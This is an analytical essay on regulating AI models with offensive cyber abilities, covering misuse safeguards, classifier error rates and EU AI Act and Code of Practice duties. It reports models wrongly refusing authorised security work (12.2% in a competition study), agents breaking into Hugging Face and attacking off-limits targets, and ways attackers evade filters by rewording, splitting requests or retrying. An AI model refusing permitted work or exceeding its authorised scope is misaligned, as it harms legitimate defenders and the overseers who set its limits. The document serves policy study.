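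Even if the user has permission, the model may go beyond it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult task and surrounds it with easy targets that are off limits. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* advertises a model that stays within the scope researchers set. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't protect against users who lie about what they have permission to attack.

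Past behaviour helps OpenAI assess users who have a history with its models. If an account has spent months reviewing one company's code and suddenly asks for ways into a bank, the change is worth investigating. But a new user has no record, and an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues say that existing refusal systems already handle requests split this way poorly.

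The best evidence of whether a user is defending or attacking would be what they do with the answer. A user who reports a flaw to the maintainer and waits for a fix is behaving like a defender, unlike one who runs the exploit on strangers' servers. OpenAI can observe some of this while its agent is doing the work, but not what happens after the user copies the exploit to another machine. A victim's complaint would come long after OpenAI had answered the request.

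### How often the safeguards get it wrong

The clearest measurement of wrongful refusals comes from a competition in which teams defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations with AI models from the competition. The models refused 291 times (12.2%), and every refusal was a mistake because the organisers had authorised everything the teams were doing.

The refusal rate depended a lot on the model. A model the researchers describe as safety-focused refused 19.5% of requests, a frontier model 10.2%, and an open-source model 6.6%. The rate also depended on vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same but avoided such words. This held even if the user had stated that the work was authorised. The researchers conclude that the models were partly matching keywords.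 Keyword matching obstructs defenders, who use these words routinely, while attackers can avoid it by choosing other words.

Requests from a competition may differ from those of a working security team, and newer models may do better. More importantly, the data included no attackers, so a model that answered every request would have got a perfect score. A developer therefore can't use the study to decide how far to loosen its safeguards.

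OpenAI's test of advanced requests has a related problem, because whether a response is right depends on whether the user is a penetration tester or a criminal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. OpenAI presents the second figure as good service to researchers, but an attacker who got into Red could expect roughly the same rate.

*CyberDualEval*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests for both errors. It gives models tasks in security analysis, proofs of concept and exploits, and assesses whether they help with legitimate work and refuse what would materially advance misuse. This design is better because a model can't do well by refusing everything or nothing. But someone has to label each task as acceptable or unacceptable in advance, and neither label would be right for every user who made the React request.

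There is much less evidence on misuse that safeguards miss. Tests like those on Anthropic's Fable 5 use people who play the attacker, so they show whether a determined tester can get through but not how often criminals do. Providers can't easily count real cases that went undetected. OpenAI's help pages give no figure for how many approved users it has removed for abuse. A regulator relying on the available numbers would therefore see the harm to defenders much more clearly than the harm from attackers, and might loosen the rules too far.

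### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the rest. Now suppose vetting cuts the malicious share to 0.01%, and the vetted users also send 1,000,000 requests.

| | All users | Vetted users |
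|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 5 |
| Honest requests flagged | 19,980 | 19,998 |
| Total flags | 20,930 | 20,093 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The classifier flags 21 honest requests for each malicious one among all users, and about 210 among vetted users. It works equally well on both groups, but malicious requests are rarer among vetted users.

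The classifier's flags are probably wrong more often for security professionals, because they ask about exploits far more than other people do. If it wrongly flagged 12.2% of their requests, the share that the models refused in the competition, only about one flag in 1,300 would be right.

A law requiring providers to block malicious requests would in practice require them to block flagged ones. Making 21 false flags for each correct one may be acceptable if a weaker model answers instead or the user has to verify their identity, but it clearly isn't if the provider has to close the account or report the user to the police. A rule about requests should therefore probably specify what happens after a flag, how many legitimate requests the provider may flag, and how many malicious ones it may miss. A ban on assisting attacks that specifies none of this leaves the provider to decide, and a provider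 that fears fines will block too much.

Rules about users have a different weakness, because vetting may screen out less misuse than the classifier it replaces. Since almost every flag on a vetted user is wrong, there is a case for switching the classifier off for them, as Blue roughly does on some models. In the example, all 100 malicious requests from vetted users would then get through, compared with 50 from the general public with the classifier on. Vetting made malicious requests ten times rarer, but it would have to make them twenty times rarer to match the classifier, which stopped nineteen out of twenty. In practice, vetted users send far fewer requests than the public, so the total could still be lower, but they also get more dangerous answers.

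A provider can judge a user more reliably from their whole record than from a single request. If false flags fell at random on 2% of honest requests, an honest user who sent 20 requests would have only about a 1 in 26,000 chance of collecting five or more flags, while an attacker would almost certainly collect that many. But false flags aren't random, because an honest penetration tester repeatedly sets off the classifier for the same reason and may look just like the attacker. Vetting helps because it gives the provider a description of the user's job to compare with the record. A rule that combined vetting with some continued monitoring would therefore work better than one that let providers stop checking users once they were approved.

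### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the PHP flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. SC Media UK wrote at the time that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

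The researchers looked for flaws in important software and reported what they found, as the operators of any access programme would want. An identity check would rightly have let them through. The danger came from the finding itself, because the maintainers needed to know where PHP was broken to repair it, and an attacker needed the same knowledge to exploit it. That knowledge became dangerous when it reached the wrong people, some time after the researchers had used the models.

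Even without the leak, attackers could have compared the old code with the new on the day of the release and got a good hint from what had changed. From that day, as in the React example, site owners and attackers both had reason to ask a model for the same proof of concept, either to test whether a site was safe or to break into one that wasn't. A provider that refused everyone would have slowed the attackers who relied on its model, but also a much larger number of site owners.

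No mass attacks were reported in the first five days, which is mildly encouraging. Owners may have installed the fixes quickly, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit at scale, and these explanations would support different rules. In either case, the confidentiality of reports and the speed of repairs strongly influenced the outcome, and restricting who may use a model affects neither directly.

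### What a legal test could rest on

To stop offensive use while protecting defensive use, a law could draw the line by intent. Intent is closest to what people object to, and criminal law on hacking tools already considers it. It can work as a test for punishing users, because a court has months to study messages, payments and what the accused did with the code. But a provider usually can't determine intent, because it has only a few seconds to judge a user who may be lying.

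Authorisation is easier to prove, because a system has an owner who either agreed to the test or didn't. OpenAI's terms already rely heavily on it. But authorisation can't separate defence from attack in research on software that anyone can install, like PHP or React. The researcher attacks a private copy and needs nobody's permission, yet the resulting exploit works on everyone else's copy too. A law could require providers to collect proof of permission for attacks on live systems. This would deal with the live-target request, but not the request for the exploit itself.

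User status would be the simplest criterion to administer. A law could give privileged access to the operators that the NIS 2 Directive already covers. But independent researchers and volunteers, whom the directive doesn't cover, find many flaws. Status also doesn't guarantee good conduct by the user, or by the model, as the Mythos 5 incident at AISI showed. If the provider grants the status, the law only confirms the discretion that providers already have. A public authority could grant it instead, but would need to work about as fast as an incident responder.

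A test based on severity doesn't require anyone to know who is asking. The law could, for example, demand stronger safeguards for working exploits that take over a server without a login than for a scanner that checks version numbers. A provider might use Linder and colleagues' framework to apply such a test consistently. But defenders most urgently need help with the most severe flaws, so a strict rule would hurt them most in a week like the one after the PHP release. Severity also changes as owners install patches, so an assessment may be wrong two months later. And when a user asks a model to search a program for unknown flaws, nobody knows how severe they will be until the model finds them.

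OpenAI combines several of these tests. It admits organisations to Red based on their status, lets them attack only what they are authorised to attack, and requires further approval for the most dangerous model. A legislator could impose a similar combination without defining attack or defence, by requiring stronger checks for more dangerous help. The law would then have to set a tolerable rate of wrongful refusals, which an auditor could check using requests known to be honest, as the competition study did. It would also have to limit how much misuse goes undetected, which the auditor would have to test mostly with simulated attackers.

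## When the EU AI Act requires a provider to restrict a model

The EU AI Act requires a provider to restrict access to a general-purpose model only when no milder measure would reduce the risk enough. This duty generally applies only to a model that the provider has put on the EU market or is about to. The Act's heaviest duties for these models depend on how capable the model is. The Act names no access restriction for them, so the provider decides how to reduce the risk. It also does not distinguish between users by intent, authorisation or status.

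The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment, and cut paperwork for smaller companies. It did not change the test for which models carry systemic risk.

### Which models carry the heaviest duties

A model counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can produce language, including code, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's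 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A specialist cyber model could fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, however much computation its training used, and a company that trained a model from scratch purely to find memory errors could make the same argument. OpenAI could not make this argument for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also count as one model under this rule.

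Under this reading, a provider could release a new cyber version of an old model and not have to comply until 2 August 2027. That is the deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a release made now if it descends from an old enough pre-training run.

The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens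 of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which, according to the Commission, include the model's number of users, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities.

The threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, so a provider whose model stays below it has no duty to notify the Commission or reduce systemic risk, even if the model writes excellent exploits. The exception is when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

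Companies that adapt someone else's model can also fall outside the rules. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company could probably train an existing model to write exploits with far less. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the company as a provider, but the company might not expect this.

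Cyber misuse is clearly the kind of risk that the Act treats as systemic. *Recital 110* gives offensive cyber capabilities that enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" as an example. Recitals guide how the Act is interpreted but don't create duties. Under Recital 110, a provider's release and distribution strategy also affects the size of the risk. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees "little doubt" that Mythos qualifies, partly because of this recital. Farrell puts Mythos in the same category.

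### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. Providers plan their computing power well in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*).

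A provider can contest the classification, but it must supply evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, and the duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. Safeguards are not grounds for contesting it because, according to the Commission, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risk after the provider has reduced that risk. They do count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. Anthropic therefore could not have avoided the classification for Mythos Preview by limiting access to about fifty organisations.

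### What Article 55 requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it
- report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

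The evaluations should take place in particular before the model first reaches the market, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 114*.

The security duty is the closest thing in the Act to an explicit access restriction. The European Commission describes its aim as preventing unauthorised access, theft and leaks, so a provider must control who can reach the model's parameters on its servers. The duty doesn't limit which customers the provider may serve.

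Under the reporting duty, providers must tell the Commission about some failures of access control. The Commission counts serious security breaches related to the model as reportable, including cases in which someone steals the parameters or the model copies itself to an outside system. It is less clear whether a provider must report a criminal's use of a customer's stolen login, unless the resulting attack causes serious harm.

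Only the duty to mitigate could require a provider to turn away users.

### From mitigation to restriction

The European Commission expects a provider's measures to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". Suppose a provider wants to open a model with strong cyber abilities to everyone and rely on its usage terms to prevent misuse. If its own tests show that criminals could use the model to attack widely used software, the terms are not effective, and the provider has to add another safeguard, such as classifiers. If skilled testers can't get round the classifiers, that may be enough for a public release. If they can, and no other safeguard makes up for the weakness, the provider has to limit who can use the model or withhold it.

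Anthropic said in early June that no developer yet had robust enough safeguards. If that was right, a general release of Mythos Preview in the EU that spring would probably have breached the duty to mitigate, and Anthropic's restriction did little more than the law required. The duty had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

A week later Anthropic decided that its new classifiers were good enough for Fable 5. If so, it could meet its duty by using classifiers on Fable 5 and vetting users of Mythos 5, which lacks them. But a provider must keep assessing the risk for as long as the model exists. If someone published a reliable way to bypass Fable's classifiers, Anthropic would have to fix them or restrict access again.

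Kuśmierz (2026), a lawyer in Poland, argues in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* that restricting access to Mythos was more than corporate responsibility, and that other providers may soon need to do the same. He relies on the Code of Practice, whose examples of mitigation include staged access and vetted users. These examples are good evidence that a provider can comply by restricting access, but they don't show that it has to.

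The argument is weakest in its use of the word "enough", because Article 55 does not state how much risk may remain after mitigation, and the Commission accepts that some will. The provider first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission would have to show that this judgement was wrong. If the model has not yet been widely released, the dispute would be about forecasts of harm.

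Other companies' voluntary practices could make the legal standard firmer by becoming the measure of what a provider must do. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act requires providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. The article is mainly about the Act's risk tiers for AI systems, and Article 55 mentions the state of the art only for evaluations, so applying the idea to mitigation is a stretch. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet the users of their most permissive cyber models. If a fourth provider offered a similar model to any paying customer without vetting them, it would struggle to explain why its measures were adequate.

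EU legislators have written more specific rules for another type of harm. The Omnibus bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Its recitals list possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters and "usage restrictions". It contains no similar ban or list for cyber models, which makes it hard to claim that Article 55 already contains a fixed duty to vet users.

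### Proportionality, scale and rival models

Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, limits what the Commission can demand. An authority choosing between equally effective measures must take the least burdensome one, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. If classifiers reduce misuse as much as vetting would, the Commission could hardly insist on vetting. The invented example in the last section illustrates this realistic possibility.

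The burden of a restriction includes harm to defenders. If it keeps European hospitals from using a model and they leave flaws unfixed as a result, it increases the risk that the provider should be reducing. A proportionate measure would therefore probably restrict exploit writing more tightly than scanning, as Claude Security does.

The Commission has described its power to restrict a model as a last resort. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said in September that the Commission could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary". But even a restriction that is costly for the provider can be proportionate if the danger is severe and the safeguards fail.

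The risk must also be large. Under the Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public security, and must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". A model that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system plausibly meets this definition, because each flaw exists on millions of machines, but a model that helps a criminal break into one company doesn't.

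A provider's lawyers could still object that "value chain" better describes a fault that passes from a model into the products built on it than an attack by one of the model's own users. The best reply is that recital 110 explicitly lists offensive cyber capabilities. The recital also mentions an event whose chain reaction could affect a whole city, so the harm probably doesn't have to reach every member state. But malicious use in general doesn't fit easily under the Act. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, tested the Act against such risks and found its coverage uneven.

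Providers can also argue that withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have something similar. This was a poor argument for Mythos Preview in April. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, cites Anthropic's test on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, and its predecessor did so twice. OpenAI also had strong cyber models by then, but it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, so attackers could not freely use that model.

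The argument was much stronger by the end of November. By then anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, so vetting the users of a model at that level now does little to stop a capable attacker. The Act allows for this to some extent, since the European Commission expects the bar for the "most advanced models" to rise over time. But a provider must still deal with the presumption based on training computation, and newer models such as Mythos 5.2 are well ahead of Mythos 5.

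Article 55 concerns the risks from a provider's own model, so the better reading is probably that rival models affect which measures are worth taking but don't remove the duty to take measures. Otherwise, every provider could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and they could all release at once with none responsible.

### Whether a limited release reaches the EU market

A company becomes a provider under the Act by placing a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as first making it available there. Making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under Recital 97, a company can do this by, for example, offering the model as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software call the model on the developer's servers.

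The definition of placing a model on the market has no minimum number of customers and does not require a public release. A developer meets it by giving a single bank in Paris access to the model, even if the bank uses free credits and wherever the developer is based. But the supply has to be commercial, so lending a model to a public body for safety tests probably doesn't count.

The table applies the definitions and the Commission's guidelines to several kinds of limited release.

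| Release | On the EU market? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One French bank gets free access through an API | Yes | One customer is enough, and the price is irrelevant |
| Only US companies get access, and their contracts forbid use in the EU | Probably not | The developer supplies nothing for use there |
| A US bank's staff in Frankfurt use their employer's access | Probably | They use the model in the EU, although the contract is American |
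| A US security company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU | Yes | The developer is the provider, unless it clearly excluded the EU; then the security company is |
| A US company repairs its software with the model and sells the software in the EU | Probably not | Only the repaired software reaches the EU |
| A developer keeps a model in-house but needs it to run a service it sells in the EU | Yes | The guidelines include internal use that is essential to such a service |
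| The EU public gets a filtered version, and US partners get an unfiltered one | Yes | Both versions count as one model if they share a pre-training run |

For Mythos Preview, the answer in April depended on whether any of the first fifty or so organisations used it in the EU. CMS thought it unclear whether the EU had any remit. The Act applies when people in the EU use an AI system's output, so CMS asked whether it would cover a model that its developer had blocked in the EU but someone used to hack systems there. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) also describes the limits of this rule as uncertain. But the rule concerns AI systems, which are finished applications, while Article 55 concerns models. An attack from abroad probably doesn't place a model on the EU market, even if it does serious damage there.

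CMS also suggested that Anthropic could rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That would be difficult once partners were using Mythos Preview to secure their own products.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, had fewer doubts. It argued that Europe needed no new law because the legal text "mostly already covers this", including for developers outside the EU. The Commission also seems to have thought that its rules were relevant. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Courthouse News, reported that the Commission was seeking information under those rules about Mythos's systemic risks before any general release. But asking a company for information does not establish that the company has a duty.

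The release of Fable 5 largely settled whether Mythos 5 was on the EU market. If Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 included the EU, the model underlying both was on the market there from that day. Anthropic then had to consider the risk to the EU from every version of the model, including the unfiltered one, because someone using a login stolen from a partner in Texas could attack a hospital in Lyon.

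A model used only inside the company is harder to classify. Recital 97 exempts purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the opposing argument that the Act covers AI systems a company places on the market or puts into service, including for its own use, but for models mentions only placing on the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission had promised to clarify which duties apply during development, but its guidelines offer no significant explanation.

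These rules give developers a reason to exclude Europeans from a limited release. If a company admits only American partners and forbids use in the EU, it probably has no duties under Article 55 for that model. If it then admits one European power company, all of those duties apply. The extra cost may be small for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have to comply for their public models anyway, but it could deter a smaller developer from giving access to European defenders, whom the Act should protect.

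### Defence and national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. Recital 24 bases this exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy.

The exemption covers only products supplied "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a dual-use model that a provider sells to both an army and banks stays within the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI could not take their access programmes out of scope by admitting a few military customers, or by describing the work as important to national security.

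The exclusion also refers to AI systems and does not mention models (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under a literal reading, a provider that supplied a general-purpose model only to a member state's intelligence agency would still have duties under Article 55. Legislators probably did not intend this, and the agency could rely on another part of the same provision, which protects member states' powers over national security. The agency could then use a version with no cyber safeguards, but the provider would still have its ordinary duties for every version it supplied to civilian customers in the EU.

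## The EU Code of Practice and voluntary staged release

A provider can use a voluntary access restriction as evidence that it complies with Article 55 of the AI Act, usually through the EU's Code of Practice. A provider that follows the Code lists the restriction among its safeguards and explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider has to reassess the risk before lifting the restriction, because that explanation relies on it.

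Independent experts wrote the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, because the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But under the Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore accept that a provider followed every step and still find its safeguards inadequate. It would then have to explain why a procedure it had endorsed was not enough, so a dispute is more likely to be about whether the provider followed the procedure.

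### From risk tiers to the Model Report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must examine, including cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by making them much easier for unskilled people or much more damaging.

A signatory first writes a framework, a general document on how it manages these risks. For cyber offence, the framework must set measurable capability tiers, including at least one above the level the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards each tier needs, estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached, and states whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,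 reads the Code as also requiring the framework to describe how the signatory will carry out the later steps, from identifying risks to securing the model. The signatory must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The provider then assesses the particular model by working out how someone could use it in a major attack and testing whether it is capable enough for that use. The testers need the version with the fewest safeguards, and must be at least as skilled at getting results from the model as the attackers they have in mind. For most risks, the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for this work. The provider must also try to defeat its own safeguards, and test them more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. For a provider that relies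 on vetting, this should mean testing whether an outsider can take over an approved account, as well as whether the model resists jailbreaks.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires outside evaluators, who must be qualified and financially independent of the provider. Exceptions apply if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter in Europe because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The European Commission plans to propose criteria for evaluators.

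Next, the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or someone bypasses its safeguards. Like Article 55, the Code sets no common limit, so each provider defines and justifies its own.

The Code addresses access restrictions in two places. Measure 5.1 lists staged access as one optional safeguard, in which the provider widens access as monitoring results come in. Measure 4.2 requires action, but only if the provider itself finds the risk unacceptable. The provider must then take measures before it proceeds, which include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it, "as necessary".

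Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report. It contains the test results, the safeguards and their weaknesses, any reports from outside evaluators that can be shared without breaching confidentiality, and a detailed justification for the release. It must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. For a restricted release, an obvious example is people outside the vetted group getting access.

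### Fifty organisations, then everyone

Suppose a provider's tests put a new model in the highest of its three cyber tiers. The provider wants to give a version without cyber safeguards to 50 vetted organisations, some of them in the EU, and later release the model to everyone with a classifier.

| Stage | What the provider documents and reassesses | What it sends the AI Office | What the AI Office can question |
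|---|---|---|---|
| Tests put the model in the top tier | Adds a higher tier, since the model must have one left to reach | The updated framework, within five business days of approval | Whether the tiers are measurable, and why the new one starts where it does |
| Before admitting 50 organisations | Full assessment, outside evaluation, justification for this release | The Model Report, by the release date | Whether the tests matched real attackers, and how the provider checks its customers |
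| While the 50 use the model | Monitors use; updates the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable | A first report on a serious cyber breach within five days of learning of the model's role, or two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Whether an incident or near miss undermines the justification |
| Before admitting everyone | New full assessment, based on public use | The updated Model Report, within five business days of approval | Whether the classifier makes up for the loss of vetting |

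The last assessment is the hardest. Suppose the 50 organisations have 2,000 users between them, one of whom is an attacker or loses an account to one. If the public release then has 5 million users and one in 10,000 is an attacker, there are 500 attackers. To keep the number of successful attackers at one, the classifier has to stop 499 of them, or 99.8%.

That is much harder than blocking 99.8% of requests, since an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The provider can reduce that chance by closing suspicious accounts. It also only has to keep the risk acceptable, not as low as before. But it can't reuse the original justification, which assumed that very few users were attackers.

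A provider might argue that it doesn't need to finish the new assessment before opening the model. The Code sets that deadline for a "deliberate change to a model", and the provider could say it has changed only who may use the model. For other material changes, including changes in how people use a model, the Code gives providers a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

In this example the argument fails because the provider is also adding a classifier, and the Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version. The argument would be somewhat stronger if the provider only stopped vetting people, but vetting is also a safeguard. Under Measure 4.2 a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable, and this provider has found it acceptable only for 50 vetted organisations. The Code would still be clearer if it listed wider access among the changes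 that require a new assessment beforehand.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release, so a provider could approve its updated report on a Monday, open the model to the public on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, and the provider promptly sends a shorter report with its reasons for proceeding, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, by which time attackers could have had the model for weeks.

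The AI Office can ask for more examples of test results, records of key decisions and descriptions of the safeguards. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if those are not enough. How closely the Office can read the reports depends on its staff. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

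### Tiers that each company writes for itself

The Code's biggest weakness is probably that providers set their own tiers. A company that wants to release a model widely can set the top tier so high that the model doesn't reach it. The published frameworks of the three leading developers show how much freedom providers have in setting these tiers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, sets no threshold for offensive cyber ability. The company's best-known access restriction, on Mythos, therefore did not result from a model crossing a threshold in that policy. Since April, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review of its Risk Reports, but the policy does not require a formal rating for cyber offence.

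OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* is its own system and defines the High and Critical ratings used for its cyber models. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework it uses to follow the Code, and has three cyber tiers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1".

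| Framework | Cyber threshold | What happens when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | None | Nothing specific to cyber |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Tier 2: automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | No release while the remaining risk is above the acceptable level |
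| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case (a structured argument that the release is safe) and an internal review before external release |

The Code requires cyber tiers, so if Anthropic is following it, the framework it gives the AI Office must contain cyber tiers that are not in its scaling policy. These may be in a separate compliance document. Anthropic wrote one for California's law on advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's framework links to it.

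OpenAI's governance framework fits the Code most closely because its tiers describe things that testers can check. But the framework may no longer suit OpenAI's models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that Astra had reached the Critical level, which applies to models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems.

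That is nearly the same as the first half of Tier 3, the highest in the governance framework. The Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, and if Astra is in Tier 3, the framework published in May has none. OpenAI may have added one since, in the unredacted version that only the AI Office sees. It was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The requirement matters because without a higher tier, a company has not committed to any further safeguards as its models improve.

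Google DeepMind would have the same problem as soon as one of its models reached its only cyber threshold. In April it added lower thresholds for some other risks, but not for cyber. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a model had reached the cyber threshold, because it depends on how much harm the company expects, and the company chooses the tests used to detect when a model is getting close. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, is positive about several changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

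Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company skip its usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the risk even assuming that the model had reached the threshold. The Code requires a full assessment before a model reaches the EU market and has no exception for small releases, so a programme like Glasswing would need that assessment even for a single European member. The exemption could still be compatible with the Code for testing that doesn't count as commercial supply.

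The Code limits a provider's freedom in several ways. A company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, keep a safety margin and, in most cases, let outsiders test the model. OpenAI's announcement in early August is an example of a safety margin, because the company treated the threshold as possibly crossed before it had proof. Outside testers may also notice if a company's tests understate what a model can do. They have less influence over where the company sets its thresholds, and under its governance framework OpenAI "may" ask for expert input but does not have to. If two providers got the same test results for equally capable models, one could still restrict its model while the other did not. The AI Office could reduce this problem by comparing the providers' frameworks, since only it receives them all in full.

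### Models similar to ones already judged safe

If a model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, the Code lets the provider skip outside evaluation before release, free access for outside evaluators afterwards, the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The provider still has to send a Model Report and explain why the exception applies.

This avoids unnecessary work when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released with less scrutiny. The provider makes the comparison itself, partly with quick benchmarks. These may not distinguish between two models that both score near the maximum, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do.

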